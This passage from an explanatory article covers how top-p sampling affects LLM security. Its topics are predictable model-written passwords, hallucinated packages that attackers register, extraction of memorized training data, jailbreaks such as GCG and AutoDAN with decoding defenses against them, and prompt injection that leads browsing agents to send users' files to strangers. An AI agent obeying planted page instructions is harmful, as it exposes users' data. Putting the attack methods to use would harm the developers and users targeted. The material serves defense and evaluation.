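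Attackers can exploit this by trying a model's most likely passwords first. *Password Strength Analysis Through Social Network Data Exposure* (2025) also found that each model tested has its own patterns, so it helps an attacker to know which model wrote the password. Irregular searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for fragments typical of Claude and Gemini passwords and found dozens of matches, including some in test code and setup instructions.

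The remedy is to get the password from a secure random generator, such as the command `openssl rand`, instead of a language model. Coding agents can run such commands but don't always do so. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 usually ran one when Irregular asked it to "generate" a password, but wrote the password itself when asked to "suggest" one. When setting up a database, agents also write their own passwords into configuration files, where a developer who never asked for a password may not notice them. According to the OECD's *AI-Generated Passwords Found Predictable and Insecure, Experts Warn* (2026), experts advise people to replace any passwords they already use that a language model wrote.

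### Invented software packages

Programmers rely on packages, which are bundles of ready-made code that anyone can publish in public repositories such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker who notices an invented name can publish malicious code under it, and anyone who later follows the same recommendation will install that code.

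Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often this could happen. They had 16 models generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and asked which packages the code needed. Of the 2.23 million package names they collected, 19.7% were invented. The average rate was 5.2% for OpenAI's models and 21.7% for the open ones. These models date from no later than early 2024, but the problem has persisted in later tests, and *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) extends the research to Rust.

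An invented package name is most useful to an attacker if it recurs. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. These names would be hard to guess without access to the model, since nearly half differed by six or more characters from the closest real package and 81% came from only one of the 16 models. An attacker who can query the model doesn't need to guess them. *PackMonitor* (2026) warns that attackers can monitor popular models' output at scale, collect the names that come up most often and register them first.

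Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, describes how Bar Lanyado put 2,500 coding questions to several models and noticed that "huggingface-cli" kept appearing, although no package had that name. Lanyado published a harmless package under that name, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. We can't tell from the count how many downloads resulted from a chatbot's advice.

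Spracklen and colleagues found that all four models they tested invented more names as temperature rose. For OpenAI's models, the rate rose slightly between temperatures 0 and 1 and steeply between 1 and 2, where GPT-3.5 reached 31.8%. The rate also rose slightly, by 1.16% on average, when they tried p at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and several values of top-k and min-p, although a lower p would be expected to reduce it. They don't give a separate figure for p.

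They conclude that these names are often the model's most probable output, so cutting the tail doesn't remove them. That is plausible, but their temperature settings may also explain the result. In the main test, they generated code at a temperature of 0.7 but asked for the list of packages at 0.01. At 0.01, a token whose logit is just 0.1 higher than another's is about 22,000 times as probable, so top-p has almost nothing left to cut. If they kept that temperature when they varied p, the test could hardly have found an effect. The low temperature could also explain some of the repetition, since a model at 0.01 gives nearly the same answer to the same question every time.

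*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that narrower decoding reduced the share of invented package names. Eight models invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named with ordinary sampling and 19.3% with greedy decoding, a reduction of about a fifth. The greedy rate did not vary between runs, as one would expect if the same invented names came back each time. Greedy decoding therefore probably made the remaining invented names easier to exploit, because attackers could predict them.

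The two hypothetical prompts below show how this happens at intermediate thresholds. For each prompt, the model can output one of 22 package names, of which one is genuine and 21 are invented. Each name is a single token. For the first prompt, the genuine name has a probability of 0.55, one invented name has 0.25, and the other 20 have 0.01 each. For the second, the genuine name has 0.25 and the main invented name has 0.55.

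| Threshold p | First prompt: any invented name | First prompt: main invented name | Second prompt: any invented name | Second prompt: main invented name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 45% | 25% | 75% | 55% |
| 0.8 | 31.3% | 31.3% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Lowering p from 1 to 0.8 produces fewer invented names on both prompts but makes the main one more common. An attacker who registers only that name will reach more users at p = 0.8. An attacker who registers all 21 will reach fewer, because the rare names no longer appear. At p = 0.5, the first prompt becomes safe, but everyone who sends the second receives the attacker's package. The safer threshold depends on how many names attackers register and how often the model's first choice is a real package.

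A better defense is to check that a package is genuine before installing it. Spracklen and colleagues point out that it isn't enough to check that the name exists, because the attacker may already have registered it. A list of trusted packages avoids that problem but needs constant updating. Programmers can also look at who published the package, how long it has existed and whether the project's official documentation mentions it.

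Developers can also make models invent fewer package names. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, giving the models relevant information lowered the rate to 11.5%, a larger improvement than greedy decoding gave. Spracklen and colleagues trained DeepSeek Coder 6.7B further on 560,000 valid responses from their main test, after filtering out the invented names. Its rate fell from 16.1% to 2.7%, but the share of programming problems it solved also fell, from 51.4% to 25.3%. *PackMonitor* proposes checking package names while the model writes them. None of these methods depends on p, and any of them can still let through a malicious package that someone has already published.

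### Memorized training text

A language model can reproduce passages from its training data word for word. If a passage contains a phone number or a credit card number, the number's owner is protected only as long as others can't get the model to write it. An attacker can often check such a number elsewhere, so one correct response among many wrong ones may be enough to expose it.

Researchers usually test for this by giving the model the start of a training passage and checking whether greedy decoding produces the rest. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, instead calculate the probability that sampling will do so. For a continuation of 50 tokens, it is

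s = P′(x₁) × P′(x₂) × … × P′(x₅₀)

where P′(x) is the probability of each correct token after truncation and rescaling, given the correct text up to that point. They can compute s by running the model over the passage once, without generating any samples. The chance of at least one exact copy in N attempts is then 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ, the formula for repeated-attempt risk with s in place of q.

In one example, Pythia 12B, an open model, gave the correct token the highest probability at each of the first 36 steps. The next correct token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different one and never returned to the passage. Top-k sampling with k = 40 had a 16.2% chance of reproducing all 50 tokens. At that rate, an attacker needs about six attempts on average, and 14 for a 90% chance of success.

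The researchers applied the method to 10,000 passages from the emails of Enron, a bankrupt energy company, which were part of the Pythia models' training data. Pythia 2.8B reproduced 1.3% of the passages with greedy decoding and 9.04% with top-k sampling at k = 40 and unlimited attempts. Pythia 12B reproduced 3.07% and 16.07%, respectively. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) similarly concludes that research based on greedy decoding misses large amounts of memorized text.

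With only a few attempts, however, greedy decoding is more effective. Hayes and colleagues counted the passages that Pythia 2.8B had at least an even chance of reproducing through sampling. Greedy decoding reproduced more passages than this until the number of sampling attempts exceeded 17. On a single attempt, narrow sampling can do slightly better than greedy decoding or wider sampling. At k = 2, about 1.5% of passages had at least a 10% chance of appearing.

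They also varied the threshold of nucleus sampling and found the same pattern as for top-k. Higher values of p allowed more passages to be extracted as the number of attempts grew, but lower values could work better when there were few attempts. They plot the extraction rates without listing them. At p = 0.9 and a temperature of 1, nearly 9,000 of the 10,000 passages had zero probability of being generated, because each contained at least one token in the tail that nucleus sampling removes.

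This protects less than it seems to, because most of those passages were already unlikely. The tail at p = 0.9 contains at most 10% of the probability, so even without truncation, a passage with a token in the tail had at most a 10% chance of appearing per attempt, and usually much less. Without truncation, about 250 of the 10,000 passages possible in principle were almost certain to appear within 100 attempts.

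Lowering p can make a passage easier to extract, but it prevents an exact copy if it removes any of the correct tokens. If the correct token has a probability of 95% at each of 50 steps, the chance of an exact copy rises from 7.7% without truncation to 100% at any p up to 0.95. If 49 of the correct tokens are certain and the other has a probability of 30%, with the remaining 70% on one wrong token, the chance of an exact copy is 30% at p = 0.9 and zero at any p up to 0.7.

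No decoding setting can create this risk in a model that hasn't learned the text, because such a model is extremely unlikely to produce an exact sequence of 50 tokens. Hayes and colleagues confirmed this with 10,000 emails that were not in Pythia's training data. Even when they required only a 10% chance of success and allowed very many attempts, the model reproduced less than 1% of these emails, compared with more than 5% of the Enron passages. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison to set the minimum probability that counts as evidence of memorization.

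The decoding method can also change which model appears to have memorized more. With greedy decoding, Pythia 1B reproduced more of the Enron passages than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size. With top-k sampling, GPT-Neo reproduced more for the same number of attempts and required chance of success. A developer who tested only with greedy decoding would wrongly pick GPT-Neo as the safer model. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) therefore calculates the probability of each passage under a realistic sampling rule.

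Lowering p is a poor defense here because people who use a model through an API can often set p themselves. Developers have more control over the training data. Hayes and colleagues found that phone numbers that appeared more often in the data were easier to extract, which is a reason to remove duplicates as well as private details before training. A provider can also limit the number of requests, but this does little to protect a passage that the model reproduces on the first attempt.

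## Choosing and testing the threshold in deployed systems

### Who sets p

Several parties can set p for the same model. The developer chooses a default and, for an open model, usually publishes it with the weights. A company that builds a product on the model may send its own value with each request, and most users never see the setting. Anyone who downloads the weights can override these choices. Keeping p secret is also weak protection. In *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models*, Naseh, Krishna and colleagues (2023) inferred hidden decoding settings from the outputs of test systems they had built on GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-Neo.

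The default settings that Lin and colleagues list for eight open models differ widely. The last two columns of the table are calculations that assume only two possible openings, one that refuses and one that complies, with temperature applied before the top-p cut. Before either is applied, the complying opening has a probability of 30% in one column and 70% in the other.

| Model | p | k | Temperature | Complies, from 30% | Complies, from 70% |
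| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 0.6 | – | 0.9 | 0 | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 0.9 | – | 0.6 | 19.6% | 80.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.95 | 64 | 1 | 30% | 70% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.95 | 20 | 0.6 | 19.6% | 80.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B and 72B | 0.8 | 20 | 0.7 | 23.0% | 77.0% |

Only Vicuna's threshold is low enough to remove an opening in this example. The other differences all come from temperature. Qwen 2.5 has a lower p than the Llama models, but it would comply slightly more often in the first case because its temperature is higher. A comparison of thresholds alone can therefore be misleading. (The Qwen 2.5 row is also less certain than the rest, because Lin and colleagues write that they matched that model's settings to Qwen 3's, yet list different values.)

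Some companies document p as a setting for customers to adjust. Cohere's *Top-k & Top-p* gives 0.75 as an example of the high values people usually choose, and explains that p acts after k if both are on. It describes the shortlist as the top tokens whose total probability doesn't exceed p, whereas Holtzman and colleagues' rule adds tokens until the total reaches p. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a p of 0.75, Cohere's description keeps one token and Holtzman and colleagues' rule keeps two. Cohere's wording may just be loose, since taken literally it would keep nothing when the top token's probability exceeds p. But a developer who moves a setting from one provider to another should check that it behaves the same way.

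### Models that no longer accept p

Anthropic has gradually removed customers' control over top-p on several of its models. Starting with Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, customers could no longer specify both temperature and top-p in one request, according to Anthropic's *Release Notes* (2025). Anthropic applied the same rule to Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic tightened its rules on sampling settings in 2026. According to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything other than its default. These settings can also cause an error on Haiku 5.5, released in October, but Sonnet 4.6 still accepts them. In August, Anthropic removed all three settings from its Python library's methods for sending messages. The announcements of Opus 5 and the Fable models don't mention top-p. Anthropic describes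 "effort", a setting with five levels from low to max, as the main way to steer Opus 5.

Anthropic's notes don't give a reason for these restrictions, so the restrictions aren't evidence that it considers any value of p unsafe. According to one entry, Sonnet 4.6's text carries a watermark, a hidden pattern that helps identify it as machine-written, but the watermark may be missing if a customer changes temperature, top-p or top-k. Anthropic doesn't give this as the reason for rejecting the settings on other models.

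When a provider fixes p, someone who attacks the model through the provider's interface can't raise p to widen the choice of tokens, and the provider's tests at the default setting apply to every customer. But customers can't choose a narrower setting, and a poor default affects all of them.

An intermediary can also determine whether p has any effect. OpenRouter forwards customers' requests to models from many companies. Anthropic's interface returns an error for p settings that Sonnet 5 doesn't accept. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that OpenRouter ignores them instead. A researcher who compared five such thresholds through OpenRouter would get five sets of responses generated with the same threshold, and might conclude that p makes no difference to safety.

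### Making a refusal more likely

Truncation never changes how tokens rank by probability, so if a complying opening ranks above a refusal, no choice of p can reverse their order. Two methods published in 2024 do change the ranking.

In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) examined the probabilities for Vicuna's first token under GCG, an attack that adds a computer-generated string of characters to a harmful request. "Sure" had most of the probability, but "Sorry" and other words that begin refusals were still among the top tokens. To make these refusal words more likely, the researchers had the model respond to 36 harmful requests, used GPT-4 to select the refusals, and trained a copy of the model on them.

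When a user sends a prompt, both versions compute a next-token distribution. SafeDecoding goes down the two rankings until they have at least five tokens in common, then gives each shared token x the value

P(x) + α × [P₂(x) − P(x)]

where P is the original model's probability, P₂ is the copy's, and α is 3 in the main tests. Finally, it rescales the values to add up to 1.

Suppose the original gives "Sure" a probability of 60% and "Sorry" 20%, while the copy gives them 45% and 35%. The formula then gives "Sure" 0.60 − 3 × 0.15 = 0.15 and "Sorry" 0.20 + 3 × 0.15 = 0.65. "Sorry" becomes the most likely opening, even though "Sure" was more likely in both versions, because the formula triples the difference between them. If the versions differ more, the value for "Sure" can be negative. "Sure" then ranks last, but its value needs further adjustment before it can serve as a probability. The method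 applies the formula only to the first two tokens, and ordinary decoding produces the rest.

SafeDecoding reduced the success rates of six kinds of jailbreak on Vicuna from 40–100% to 0–9%. On Llama 2, which has stronger safety training, the highest rate fell from 32% to 4%. Each token took 7% longer to generate on Vicuna and 3% longer on Llama 2. Scores on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of general helpfulness, fell from 6.70 to 6.63 for Vicuna and from 6.38 to 6.07 for Llama 2.

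These success rates come from a search for refusal phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". The search would count a response that refuses and then complies as a refusal, and the researchers report 31 such responses out of 250. But they also had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of responses from 1 to 5. For GCG on Vicuna, the average fell from 4.7 to 1.12, so this miscounting can't explain most of the improvement.

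SafeDecoding was also tested with top-p sampling. Attacks on Vicuna succeeded slightly more often as p rose, because sampling could again pick the harmful tokens that the method had made less likely. This fits the one-step condition, since a lower p favors refusals once they rank first.

The other method treats a large nucleus as a warning sign. In *Alignment-Enhanced Decoding*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) observed that the nucleus often contains more tokens during a jailbreak than during ordinary use. They attribute this to competition between response openings that comply and those that refuse. Their index is the size of the nucleus divided by the model's largest nucleus on harmless prompts, so a value above 1 suggests an attack.

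The method then runs the model a second time on the response so far, without the user's prompt. The attack text can influence this run only through what the model has already written. For each of the first 30 tokens, the method mixes the logits from the two runs:

new logit = (1 − c) × logit with the prompt + c × logit without it

The weight c depends on how many more tokens the nucleus contains with the prompt than without it. Ignoring a constant that developers can adjust, c is 0.5 when the nucleus is the same size in both cases and 0.993 when it has five more tokens with the prompt. Unlike SafeDecoding, this method requires no extra training.

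Against AutoDAN, which automatically evolves fluent jailbreak prompts, the refusal rate rose from 43.5% to 79.5% on Llama 2 and from 45.5% to 76.3% on Vicuna, but only from 22% to 34% on Gemma 1.1. The warning sign, an index above 2, appeared in 1% of Gemma's AutoDAN cases, compared with 83% of Vicuna's.

Generation took about 4% longer per token. On a set of ordinary instructions, wrongful refusals rose from 2% to 8% for Guanaco-7B and by no more than two percentage points for the other four models. Each test set had only 90 prompts, so Guanaco's increase is about five extra refusals. Liu and colleagues identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "illegal" and "As a", which could easily appear in a harmful answer.

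It's hard to say which defense is better. Without any defense, GCG succeeded on Vicuna 100% of the time in the SafeDecoding tests and 40% of the time in Liu and colleagues' tests, so the two groups weren't facing equally strong attacks. Both sets of results also come from old models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Later defenses work at other points in the process. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* preserves the refusals a model would make under greedy decoding, and latent adversarial training changes the weights. Anthropic runs separate classifiers on requests to Claude Fable 5 and on its responses as the model generates them. A classifier can stop a harmful response regardless of which tokens were sampled, but it can also stop a harmless one. Customers can choose to have refused requests sent automatically to another model.

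### How to test a threshold

A fair test of p keeps everything else the same, including the model version, system prompt, temperature and k. The temperature should be the one the service will use, because a very low temperature leaves almost no probability on the tokens that p would remove. Testers should also confirm that p has an effect. At a p close to 0, repeating the same request for a short story should produce nearly identical stories. If the stories vary as much as at p = 1, the system is probably not applying the setting.

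Testing two thresholds isn't enough, because the risk can rise and then fall as p gets lower. A reasonable set would be 1, 0.95, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, plus greedy decoding for comparison.

The test prompts should include ordinary requests, in roughly the proportions that users send them, and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, to reveal wrongful refusals. They should also include plain harmful requests and jailbreaks. Testers should develop the jailbreaks separately for each threshold, since an attack tuned at p = 1 may understate the danger at p = 0.5. They should also keep the results for each group separate, because a single average would depend mostly on how many prompts of each kind they included.

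Detecting a small difference in safety between thresholds takes a lot of data. Suppose the true rate of harmful responses is 3% at one threshold and 2% at another. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, testers need about 3,800 responses at each threshold, each to a different prompt. Using the same prompts at both thresholds can reduce this number. Sending the same prompt many times is a poor substitute for testing more prompts, because 20 responses to one prompt provide information only about that prompt.

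Many responses per prompt are necessary for measuring repeated-attempt risk, however, and far more than the one to ten that Larsen recommends for typical behavior. If h out of M responses to a prompt are harmful, the estimated chance of at least one harmful response in N attempts is

R(N) = 1 − C(M − h, N)/C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and N is no larger than M. This is the chance that N responses picked at random from the M include a harmful one. With 2 harmful responses out of 50, the estimate for ten attempts is 36.3%. Putting the observed rate of 4% into the simpler formula 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ gives 33.5%, which is too low on average. Testers should calculate R(N) for each prompt and only then take the average.

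The person or program judging the responses shouldn't know which threshold produced them. People should also check a sample from every threshold, in case the automatic judge makes more mistakes on unusual text. Naseh and colleagues estimate that having 20 crowd workers rate 100 paragraphs from each of nine decoding configurations, at $3.50 per rating, would cost $63,000. That expense may be one reason companies keep the default threshold. The results apply only to the model tested, so testers need to repeat at least part of the test after an update.

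### A medical information service

For a service that answers questions about medicines, the main danger is a wrong answer to an ordinary question rather than a jailbreak. A refusal can also harm someone who needs advice. The developer could start testing with 1,000 questions whose answers a pharmacist has checked.

Suppose each question has one right and one wrong answer. The model gives the right one a probability of 97% on 900 questions, 60% on another 60, and 30% on the remaining 40. If the service draws one answer per question, lowering p reduces the number of errors. The service could instead draw five answers and send the question to a pharmacist whenever the answers differ.

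| Threshold p | One answer: errors | Five answers: sent to a pharmacist | Five answers: errors that get through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 79 | 215 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 52 | 88 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

With one answer per question, p = 0.5 is the best of the three thresholds, but its 40 errors are systematic, so asking again doesn't reveal them. With five answers, p = 0.9 is best. At p = 1, random errors on the 900 easy questions cause 127 unnecessary referrals. Lowering p to 0.9 removes those errors and leaves enough variety on the hard questions to expose most of the errors there.

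The best threshold therefore depends on what the service does with the answers. Drawing five answers costs about five times as much as drawing one, and someone has to review 88 questions in every thousand. A service that can't afford this might choose a low p and check doses against a reliable database. Either way, the developer should test the model on real questions first, because sampling would help less if the model were confidently wrong more often than in this example.

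### An agent that reads untrusted pages

An agent that browses the web faces the opposite problem. Attackers plant instructions in some pages, for example to send the user's files to a stranger. They usually get one attempt per user but can test the instructions on a copy of the model first.

Suppose crude planted texts behave like the invented prompt with a 2% risk, and well-tuned ones behave like the invented prompt with a 55% risk. At p = 0.95, the crude texts never work and the well-tuned ones work 57.9% of the time. The table shows how often the agent follows the hidden instructions for different shares of well-tuned texts.

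| Share of tuned texts | p = 1 | p = 0.95 | p = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 7.3% | 5.8% | 10% |
| 50% | 28.5% | 28.9% | 50% |
| 100% | 55% | 57.9% | 100% |

In this example, p = 0.5 is never better than p = 0.95, and it is much worse against skilled attackers. Full sampling becomes slightly safer than p = 0.95 once more than 41% of the texts are tuned. A developer could reasonably start with an ordinary threshold such as 0.95, but more than half of the tuned texts still work at every threshold in the table.

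Limiting what the agent can do offers more protection. In October 2026, Anthropic changed the tool that opens web pages in its Managed Agents service so that it opens only addresses that have already appeared in the session, such as in a user's message, a search result or an earlier page. Anthropic says this reduces the risk of data theft. If planted text tells the agent to add a customer's details to an address and open it, the new address exists only in the agent's output, so the tool returns an error. Customers can also restrict the tool to certain sites. Under another policy, the server evaluates each action and can allow it, block it or wait for a person's approval.

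If checks like these stop nine out of ten harmful actions, the risk from a tuned text at p = 0.95 falls from 57.9% to 5.8%. The checks work the same way on models that don't let developers set top-p.

Testers should run the agent in an isolated copy of the system and count its harmful actions, since it may not act on alarming text it writes and may send the files without writing anything unusual. They should test each planted page with many different user tasks. They should also report how many copies of the agent the worst page misleads, because two thresholds with the same average could differ greatly in how many users a single page can harm.
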